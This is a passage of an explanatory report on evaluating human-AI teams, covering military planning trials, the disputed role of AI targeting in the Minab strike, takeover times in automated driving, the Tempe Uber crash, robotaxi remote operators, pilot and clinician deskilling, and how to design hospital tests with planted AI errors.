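England's new trial of AI in breast screening could provide better evidence. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If its researchers record each reader's opinion before and after the reader sees the AI's result, and follow up the women whom arbitrators decide not to recall, they could measure correlated error and the quality of overrides.

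### Air Force planning experiments

Joint decisions in military planning are different because planners choose among many possible plans and may never learn whether another would have worked better. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The third took place in Las Vegas, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Six industry teams and one Air Force team supplied AI tools that generated plans for a simulated battle. A plan might set out a bomber's route and the refuelling aircraft and cyber support it needs.

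According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the AI tools produced plans in under a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. People typically took around 19 minutes. Judges considered 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

These figures compare machines with people. They don't include a score for the plan that a crew finally chose with the AI's help, although the Air Force colonel who led the work stressed that humans still make the final decisions. They also compare the best machine with typical human performance. DVIDS doesn't report how the other tools scored, how many plans the judges assessed or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

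AI may reduce the time needed to generate plans by much more than the time needed to reach a decision. Suppose an AI produces ten plans in one minute and the crew spends 12 minutes comparing and correcting them. The crew would then decide in 13 minutes instead of 19, a saving of 32% rather than 90%. One participant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", which suggests that crews still had work to do.

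A crew that picked at random from the best tool's plans would choose a viable one 97% of the time. It could do better by spotting the unviable plans, or worse by making harmful changes to viable ones. Viability is also a weak standard if the crew's task is to find the best plan.

Ten plans from one AI are not independent, so they can all share the same error. If the AI doesn't know that an airfield has closed, every plan may depend on that airfield, and comparing the plans with one another will not reveal the problem. The organisers already had people introduce airfield closures and delays by hand, because the simulation couldn't fully represent the weather. In a future experiment, they could withhold news of a closure from the AI, tell one crew member, and record whether that person speaks up and whether the crew changes its choice.

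To score the team, judges would rate the final plans of crews with and without AI, along with the plan the AI ranked highest, without knowing their source. The organisers would time every crew from receiving the task to committing to a plan.

### The Minab school strike

After a real operation, investigators have to reconstruct a decision from whatever records exist. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

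The deaths and the use of AI in the campaign are well established, but AI's role in this strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

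Some of these accounts could be true together. A person may have approved the strike and still relied too heavily on the AI. The software may have worked as designed but used an outdated record. If reviewers checked the target against that same record, their approval added little protection, no matter how many of them there were. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

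A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but that doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed this target, because several teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have reviewed some targets before the war began. Investigators would need to know what the AI displayed about the school, how old the intelligence each reviewer saw was, and how long each reviewer spent on the target. They would also need to find out whether the reported warnings reached the person who approved the strike.

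## Measuring recovery when the AI fails or hands back control

A doctor who reviews an AI's advice makes a decision in every case, but someone who supervises an automated car or aircraft may have nothing to decide for hours and then have to act within seconds when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

People often respond late because they have stopped watching closely, which is called automation complacency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, the US National Transportation Safety Board cites evidence of this complacency in air traffic control, aviation, shipping and industrial monitoring. People are worse at noticing rare failures, so the supervisor of a more reliable system has more reason to look away and less practice at stepping in.

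People may not act even when they are watching. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise highly reliable automation on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it, despite reminders to supervise the car or explicit instructions about its limits. They had probably come to expect the car to deal with it.

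Drivers need time to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response, and get their hands and feet back to the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and understanding the alert.

### Three measures of a takeover

- Takeover time = the time from an alert, or from a critical event if there is no alert, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control
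- Quality of control = how safely the driver handles the vehicle after taking over
- Time to recover = the time from the failure until performance returns to its normal range and stays there

Takeover time depends on what counts as taking control. Many researchers use a steering movement of 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed 10% of the way, but others set different thresholds or don't report one. A driver can also have a short takeover time and still recover badly, for example by grabbing the wheel in one second and swerving into the next lane.

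Evaluators therefore also record how hard the driver brakes and swerves, whether the car leaves its lane, and how close it comes to a collision. They usually express this as time to collision, the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

Recovery can take much longer than the takeover. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. An evaluator who stopped recording when the driver first touched the wheel would miss almost all of this period. To measure recovery, the evaluator has to define the normal range beforehand, for example from the same driver's lane-keeping during manual driving.

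### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how some conditions changed the average takeover time when researchers compared them within the same study.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
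|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration alert, compared with a visual alert alone | −1.41 seconds |

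The figures for closed eyes and for types of alert come from five or fewer studies each.

Drivers took control more slowly when they had more time to do so, probably because they checked their mirrors and adjusted their posture first. The slowest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A long takeover time can therefore reflect sensible preparation, while a short one may mean the driver was in danger and had to react at once. Evaluators can't interpret takeover times without knowing how much time was available.

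Practice effects are a bigger problem for testing. Drivers took control a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. A real driver may face a first takeover after months without a failure. The first takeover in an experiment is closest to that situation, so evaluators should report it separately instead of averaging it with later ones.

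Only five of the studies used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know that they can't get hurt, which may make them less hurried, but they also expect something to go wrong because they are in a study.

Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, built models to predict how well drivers take over control. They used data from 753 simulated takeovers and checked the models against 729 others, mostly from unrelated researchers. The models accurately predicted takeover time, time to collision and crash probability, but predicted braking only moderately well. The time available, traffic density and practice mattered much more than the driver's age or what the driver had been doing. However, according to Zhang and colleagues, the experiments behind the models all used the same scenario, in which two crashed vehicles blocked the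 lane.

The effect of traffic is less settled. Zhang and colleagues estimated that taking account of other vehicles raised a typical takeover time from 2.15 to 2.58 seconds. A separate review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, associated heavier traffic with shorter times. Traffic gives drivers more to check but may also make them feel more rushed, so evaluators should test a car in both light and heavy traffic. The review also found that alerts shortened takeover time by 64.7% and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, by 14.8%.

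### Why the slowest drivers matter most

At 120 km/h, a car travels 33.3 metres every second, so it covers 100 metres if the driver needs 3 seconds to take over and 233 metres if the driver needs 7.

Suppose the car detects a stopped lorry 200 metres ahead and alerts the driver. With firm braking (8 metres per second squared), the car needs about 69 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within 3.9 seconds. If 95 out of 100 drivers take 3 seconds and five take 7, the average of 3.2 seconds looks safe even though five drivers hit the lorry at full speed, because the car reaches it after 6 seconds, before they start braking.

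Evaluators should report how long the slowest drivers took to respond and how many never did. Zhang and colleagues note that published averages are too low because they leave out drivers who didn't react. They also found that response times tended to vary more in conditions with longer averages (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slower responses were. But they consider their data unsuitable for deciding how much warning is safe, because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

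Small experiments rarely include cases where someone fails to take over in time. Many of the studies had only about 20 participants. Even if all 20 take over in time, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h (44 mph), with an operator behind the wheel ready to take over. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

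| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
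| About 1.0 | Still suppressing braking | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control of the car to the operator | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software's designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had also programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if braking could only reduce the force of a crash. The software relied on the operator to intervene but didn't alert her when the emergency began.

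The operator had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Avoiding it would have been difficult at the lower end of that range, because the driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of the woman entering an attentive driver's normal field of view as the car left a curve. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers who were supposed to be monitoring the road took 2.14 seconds on average, although they didn't have their hands hovering over the wheel, which Uber required of its operators.

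This crash also shows how misleading takeover time can be. The operator took over 0.18 seconds after the alert, faster than any average in the 129 studies, but she was reacting to what she saw on the road. The alert came far too late to help. She could respond to an alert, as she had earlier in the trip, when she took control three seconds after the system sounded one because it was disengaging.

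Uber's organisational failures had begun months earlier. In autumn 2017, the company cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cameras pointed at operators. Their few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos, even though she had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

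Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, because the Uber and Volvo radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 16 km/h (10 mph) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent British test on a closed track, the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

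The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The NTSB's analysis supports assigning more responsibility to Uber, because it describes people as very poor at monitoring automation. Uber relied on operator monitoring as the main defence against known weaknesses in its software but rarely checked that operators were doing it.

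An evaluator could have found each weakness before the crash. Replaying recordings of people crossing mid-block would have tested the software, sampling the camera footage would have shown how often operators looked away, and checking how many videos supervisors reviewed would have tested the organisation's oversight.

### Driverless cars and their remote staff

Driverless taxis still have human teammates. A car can request advice from a remote worker when its software is uncertain how to proceed. Other staff deal with collisions, speak to passengers and the police, or travel to a stranded car. These workers and the fleet form a team, and much of their coordination happens out of passengers' sight.

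In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026) and the other six described a range of requests from cars, such as for help with an unusual road closure or a blocked pick-up area, or for a check on whether a passenger has left a mess. The worker looks through the car's cameras and approves its plan or suggests another path. All the companies say that the car determines whether it can follow the advice safely.

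The work of remote staff can change quickly, as it did at Motional. In 2022, about 90% of the company's remote sessions involved unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6% after the company improved its cars' ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles. A test of the remote staff based on the 2022 requests would now cover little of their job.

The companies disclosed much less about speed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports how long a signal takes to travel between car and worker. The table lists these delays alongside what the companies wrote about remote driving.

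| Company | One-way signal delay | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the worker, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | No, but US staff can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
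| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, whose signals take a tenth of a second longer. The extra delay matters much less for advice than for remote driving, because a worker needs seconds to understand a scene. The total wait, which includes queueing, reading the scene and answering, affects passengers and other road users. Waymo puts its average at "a matter of seconds" and adds that its cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies. None of the seven companies gave Markey a distribution of waiting times, and all refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

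Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, but withheld its official ratio. Those figures imply about 43 vehicles per worker. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports the same estimate for Waymo, along with figures from two Chinese companies, 40 for WeRide and 20 for Pony AI. WeRide's figure was 10 a year earlier, and the company still has one worker for every three vehicles in Saudi Arabia.

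These ratios are a weaker measure of workload than they appear to be. Waymo's staff answer requests from a shared pool rather than watching 43 cars each, so their workload depends on how often requests arrive and how long each takes to answer. Suppose ten workers serve 400 cars and need 30 seconds per request. They can answer 20 requests a minute, which is enough when ten arrive each minute. If 200 arrive at once, the last car waits ten minutes for its answer, although the ratio is still 40 cars to one worker.

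On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

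The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also made Waymo slower to answer the hotline that emergency crews use. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

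Some robotaxis also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately. Testing one worker with one car would not reveal this problem or the backlog.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by July 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Average performance over so many miles is a poor guide to a few hours in which hundreds of cars need help at once. An evaluator could simulate a power cut, send requests from many cars to the real staff, and record the longest waits, the number of blocked junctions and how long the queue takes to return to normal. The test should include emergency crews calling the hotline.

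A recovery test should also include wrong advice from humans. Markey's office describes an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. This shows that the car's own check can fail, but not how often cars accept bad advice. Evaluators can plant wrong advice in a simulation and count how often the car rejects it, much as researchers gave radiologists wrong suggestions from an AI.

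### Planned failures in aviation

Airlines have long tested pilots by making things go wrong in a simulator, but the results depend on whether the crew expects the failure. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies they regularly practised. The pilots responded well when each emergency occurred in the way they knew from training. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Testers therefore have to surprise pilots to find out whether they recognise when to use a procedure, because a scheduled failure only shows whether they know it.

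Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable. But when the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

A crew also has to reorganise after a failure. If an AI stops passing on information, someone else must notice, take over the task and tell the others. Jamie Gorman and colleagues measure this reorganisation through changes in communication. In *Measuring Real-Time Team Cognition During Team Training* (2020), they analysed all-human medical teams and submarine crews during simulated emergencies. Every team's communication pattern changed significantly in response to difficult events, but less experienced teams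 tended to change later and sometimes ineffectively.

One way to detect such a change is to calculate entropy, which measures how varied a pattern is:

Entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of messages that each member sends, and Σ means adding up the results for all members. If an AI pilot, a navigator and a photographer each send a third of the messages, entropy is 1.58. If the AI stops sending messages and the other two send half each, entropy drops to 1. Software can recalculate entropy every second from the last minute of messages and show when the pattern changes and when it settles.

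In *Evaluating Sociotechnical Dynamics in a Simulated Remotely-Piloted Aircraft System*, Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019) used entropy to study the drone crews described earlier. They examined four missions in which the AI pilot failed unexpectedly, tracking the crew's communication, their use of the controls and the aircraft's movement. Tracking all three can show whether a failure disrupted the conversation, the flying or both. Four unplanned failures are too few to establish how quickly such crews usually recover, so evaluators need to plan failures and give each crew the same ones.

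Suppose an AI pilot fails during a mission. The crew's communication changes 40 seconds later and settles after four minutes, and the crew returns to its usual rate of photographing targets after six. An evaluator should report all three of these times. A crew that notices the failure within 40 seconds but takes six minutes to recover needs a better backup plan, whereas a crew that takes five minutes to react needs a clearer warning.

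A team can recover without returning to its old pattern of communication. If the AI stays offline, the navigator and photographer should keep talking more than they did before the failure. A team can also return to its usual pattern because it hasn't noticed that the AI's information is still wrong. Evaluators can therefore use changes in communication to time a team's response, but they need mission results to judge whether the response worked.

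### Loss of skill

People can take over only if they can still do the work themselves. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route and recognising failed instruments. A test of hand-flying alone would have missed these problems.

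The best-known evidence from medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. Four Polish centres had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

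| | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers still found lower odds of detecting an adenoma after the AI's introduction when they adjusted for other factors.

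The study can't establish that the AI caused the decline, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for years.

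Another result supports the critics. In the second period, doctors working with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first period. If the AI helped, something else must have lowered detection. Loss of skill could be the cause, but so could heavier workloads or patients with fewer adenomas, either of which would lower the rates both with and without AI.

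Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may still have known how to recognise an adenoma. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully without the AI. A reminder or a few days without AI might improve a careless search, while a lost skill would need retraining.

A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, keep their workloads similar, and then test everyone without it. If every examination were independent, the study would need about 820 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would need more in practice because one doctor's results tend to resemble each other. Testing the doctors again after a few weeks without AI would help show whether they had lost a skill or only a habit. Hospitals that already use AI can start more simply, by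 switching it off for a random sample of examinations and tracking each doctor's detection rate over time.

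## Designing a test of a whole team

A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI has to combine measures of reliance, communication, awareness and recovery in one test plan. The plan sets out who takes part, which mistakes the AI will make, what evaluators will compare the team with, and which results would lead the hospital to reject the AI.

In an invented example, an AI monitors the heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood tests of patients on ordinary wards. When a patient seems to be deteriorating, it sends a warning and a probable cause to the hospital's emergency team of two nurses, a junior doctor and a senior doctor. The team already uses a paper score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The hospital wants to know whether the team treats patients sooner with the AI, and what happens when the AI is wrong.

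Wojton and colleagues ask for team measures that are relevant to the mission, quantitative and objective. The main measure here could be the time from the first abnormal sign in the patient's data to the start of the right treatment. If timing started at the AI's warning instead, a late warning would not count against the AI, and teams without the AI would have no starting point.

### Comparison groups

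The evaluators would randomly assign whole teams to work with the paper score alone or with the score and the AI. They couldn't assign individuals, because a nurse who saw a warning would pass it on to the other three. Both groups would need the same monitors, patient notes and training time. If only the AI teams had a practice session, the practice itself might make them faster.

The evaluators would also run the AI alone on the same patients to complete the three-way comparison of people, AI and team. The AI can't give anyone a drug, so this comparison covers only detecting the deterioration and naming the right cause.

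The plan must also specify how the AI fits into the team's work. Singh and Szajnfarber note that engineers can design the same car function either to warn a driver who drifts out of a lane or to steer the car back. The hospital could likewise send warnings to all four members, send them only to the senior doctor, or let the AI call the team out automatically. Testing each extra arrangement requires another group of teams, so a hospital with few teams should test the one it intends to use.

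### Planting errors

A good AI may make no mistakes in a day of testing, so evaluators have to plant some. In the example, each team treats eight simulated patients.

| Patients | What the AI does | What evaluators record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Warns in time and names the right cause | How much sooner the team starts the right treatment |
| 1 | Gives no warning although the patient is deteriorating | Whether anyone notices from the ordinary monitors |
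| 1 | Warns in time but names the wrong cause | Whether the team looks for another cause |
| 1 | Warns about a stable patient | Whether the team starts a needless treatment |

In the case where the patient's symptoms are attributed to the wrong cause, the evaluators could tell only one nurse about a new medicine that explains the symptoms. They would then record whether the nurse mentions it and whether the doctors act on it. A test of one clinician at a time could not include this exchange.

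*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* describes a test of a similar kind of AI, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten historical cases using three designs that combined AI recommendations and explanations in different ways. With every design, participants did better when the AI was most accurate and worse when it was most misleading. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that the researchers want evaluators to measure people and AI together across a range of challenging cases. The participants worked alone, so the study did not test whether a colleague would have caught the errors.

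In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave physicians dangerous AI advice in a more realistic setting. Working one at a time, 38 intensive-care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers wrote the AI's advice, which was safe for four patients but recommended far too much or too little of a treatment for the other two. The first patient always came with safe advice, which gave the physicians some reason to trust the AI.

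The physicians said they would stop the AI from giving the treatment automatically in 83% of the unsafe cases and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior would probably have rejected the advice. A test of a whole team includes the senior doctor, so evaluators can observe that decision instead of assuming it. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that extreme doses may have made the errors easier to catch, and the physicians were under no time pressure.

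An experimenter playing the bedside nurse tried to talk physicians out of some of their decisions and succeeded only 5% of the time. This is weak evidence of how often real colleagues would succeed, because the experimenter followed a script and could give only standard replies.

Errors the AI has actually made are better for testing a team than invented ones. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked an AI's recommendations for 6,928 past patients. The recommendations improved on the original clinicians' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen it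 31.8% of the time. A hospital could check its own records in the same way and build test scenarios from the cases its AI got wrong.

Other clinicians should try out the scenarios first to check that the planted errors are errors. When Festor's team did this, the doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Evaluators also need to tell participants afterwards that the errors were planted, or participants may distrust the real AI for no good reason.

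A test with planted errors has a higher error rate than normal work, so its overall average is misleading. Suppose the AI saves the team four minutes when it is right and delays it by six when it misses the problem or names the wrong cause. Over the seven deteriorating patients in the test, the average saving is (5 × 4 − 2 × 6) ÷ 7, or about 1.1 minutes. If the AI is right about 90% of deteriorating patients on the wards, the expected saving is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 minutes. Evaluators should report the results for right and wrong advice separately, then calculate the average using the error rate they expect in normal work. This average may still be optimistic if the planted errors make the team more suspicious than usual.

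### Ordinary crews

A hospital testing an AI should include more than the staff who are keenest on it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that operational testers in the US Air Force are supposed to use "representative personnel", meaning the kind of people who will operate the system in service. The hospital could pick names at random from the rota, including night staff, temporary staff and people who dislike the AI, and release them from other duties to take part.

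Volunteers may differ from the staff who will use the system. In Festor and colleagues' study, 21% of the physicians had some experience of AI research. Technical problems can distort a sample further. Eye tracking worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians, and 32% of those 19 were senior, compared with 55% of all 38.

Students are easier to recruit than staff. The nurse study was part of a course, which helps explain why it had 462 participants when the same laboratory's projects usually have 20 to 30. But only 12 of the 462 were licensed nurses, which is too few to show whether experienced staff respond to misleading advice the same way students do.

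Evaluators also have to decide whether team members should know each other. Bienefeld and colleagues randomly assigned intensive-care staff to teams of four whose members had never worked together in the same team. That suits a hospital where the emergency team changes with every shift. A tank crew that trains together for months should stay together in the test, since its members already know each other's habits.

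### Leaving the team free to ignore the AI

A test that makes people use a system can't measure reliance. If hospital policy requires the team to visit every patient the AI flags, the team will visit them all however much it trusts the AI, so the visit rate measures obedience to the policy.

Such a test still shows how well the team performs under the policy, which matters if the hospital plans to keep it. To also measure reliance, evaluators need decisions that the team is free to make. For instance, when the AI flags two patients at once, the team can choose whom to see first. It can also accept the likely cause given by the AI or test for another.

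Teams that choose to open the AI's explanation may be more careful in general, so comparing teams that used the AI with teams that ignored it would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of that extra care. The evaluators should compare all the teams that had the AI with all the teams that didn't, however much each team used it.

### Finding out why a team acted as it did

Suppose a team with the AI takes 12 minutes to act on a correct warning. The log records the delay but not its cause, and each possible cause needs a different remedy.

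| Cause of the delay | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the warning | Nobody opened it, and nobody remembers it afterwards | Change the alert |
| The team didn't believe it | Members opened it but rated their trust in it as low | Reduce false alarms, or show staff how accurate the AI is |
| Each member expected another to respond | All four opened it, and in interviews they name different people as responsible | Assign the task to one person |
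| The team was busy with another patient | Video shows the other patient, and workload ratings are high | Add staff or agree on priorities |

Triangulation means using several methods to study the same result. In this test, the evaluators would link each patient's time to treatment to the team's behaviour, questionnaire answers and interviews. They would ask how much each member trusted this warning, because a general rating of the AI can't explain one delay. Then they would interview the members separately while replaying the video, before the team discusses its performance. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and after a discussion they may all give the same account.

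In *A Multi-Method Approach to Evaluating Human-System Interactions during Operational Testing*, Thomas, Wojton and colleagues (2017) timed how long ten attack-helicopter pilots took to find the first threat and measured their workload with a NASA questionnaire. Without a threat-detection aid, the pilots took longer when there were few threats than when there were many. With the aid, the number of threats made no difference. The workload scores followed a similar pattern, so the researchers concluded that workload explained the delays.

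The agreement makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of the questionnaire, but it doesn't prove that workload caused the delays. When there are only a few threats, the first may take longer to come into view, and a pilot who has searched for a long time may rate the work as harder. Thomas and colleagues recommend adding qualitative methods, such as interviews, to help decide whether a problem calls for more training or a better display.

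Methods can also disagree. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a US Army study of crews operating a simulated robotic vehicle in gunnery exercises, found that performance ratings or self-reports did not fully capture trust within the team. If the hospital's teams report high trust but keep checking the AI's warnings against the paper score, the evaluators should ask them why instead of averaging the two results. The teams may trust the AI but still have to fill in the score for their records.

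### Setting pass and fail thresholds

Evaluators who choose a threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the AI passes. If they test five independent measures on an AI that makes no difference, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Air Force writes its thresholds into a test master plan beforehand. The hospital could do the same with two:

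- When the AI is right, teams with it start the right treatment at least three minutes sooner on average, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.
- When the AI misses the problem or names the wrong cause, the 95% confidence interval rules out an average delay of four minutes or more compared with teams that have no AI.

An AI that saved four minutes when it was right and added six when it was wrong would fail the second threshold, even if it saved time on average. Clinicians have to decide how much delay is acceptable based on how it would affect patients.

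Requiring an AI to pass several thresholds makes a useless AI less likely to pass, but also makes a good one more likely to fail by chance. If a good AI has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent thresholds, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three. A test plan should therefore set thresholds for only the few measures that matter and use the others to help explain the results.

Some harms are too uncommon to test this way. Suppose 20% of teams in both groups would start a needless treatment after a false alarm. The evaluators would need about 250 teams per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of ten percentage points, and no hospital has that many. A hospital could instead set a limit on the number of needless treatments in the test and keep counting them once the AI is in use.

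### Counting teams instead of people

The unit of analysis is the thing that counts as one observation. Four people treating a patient together produce one treatment time, so ten teams of four supply ten observations of the average treatment time. Giving each team more patients makes its average more precise, but the number of observations is still ten.

The number of teams also limits how strong the evidence can be. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization* gives an example with ten people, five of whom have black hair. There are 252 ways to assign five of the ten to a treatment, but only two if the five with black hair have to be in the same group.

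An exact test lists every way the evaluators could have divided the teams and calculates the share that would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. With four teams in each group, there are 70 possible allocations. Even if all four AI teams are faster than all four others, a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.029, because the mirror-image allocation is equally extreme.

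| Teams in each group | Possible allocations | Lowest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

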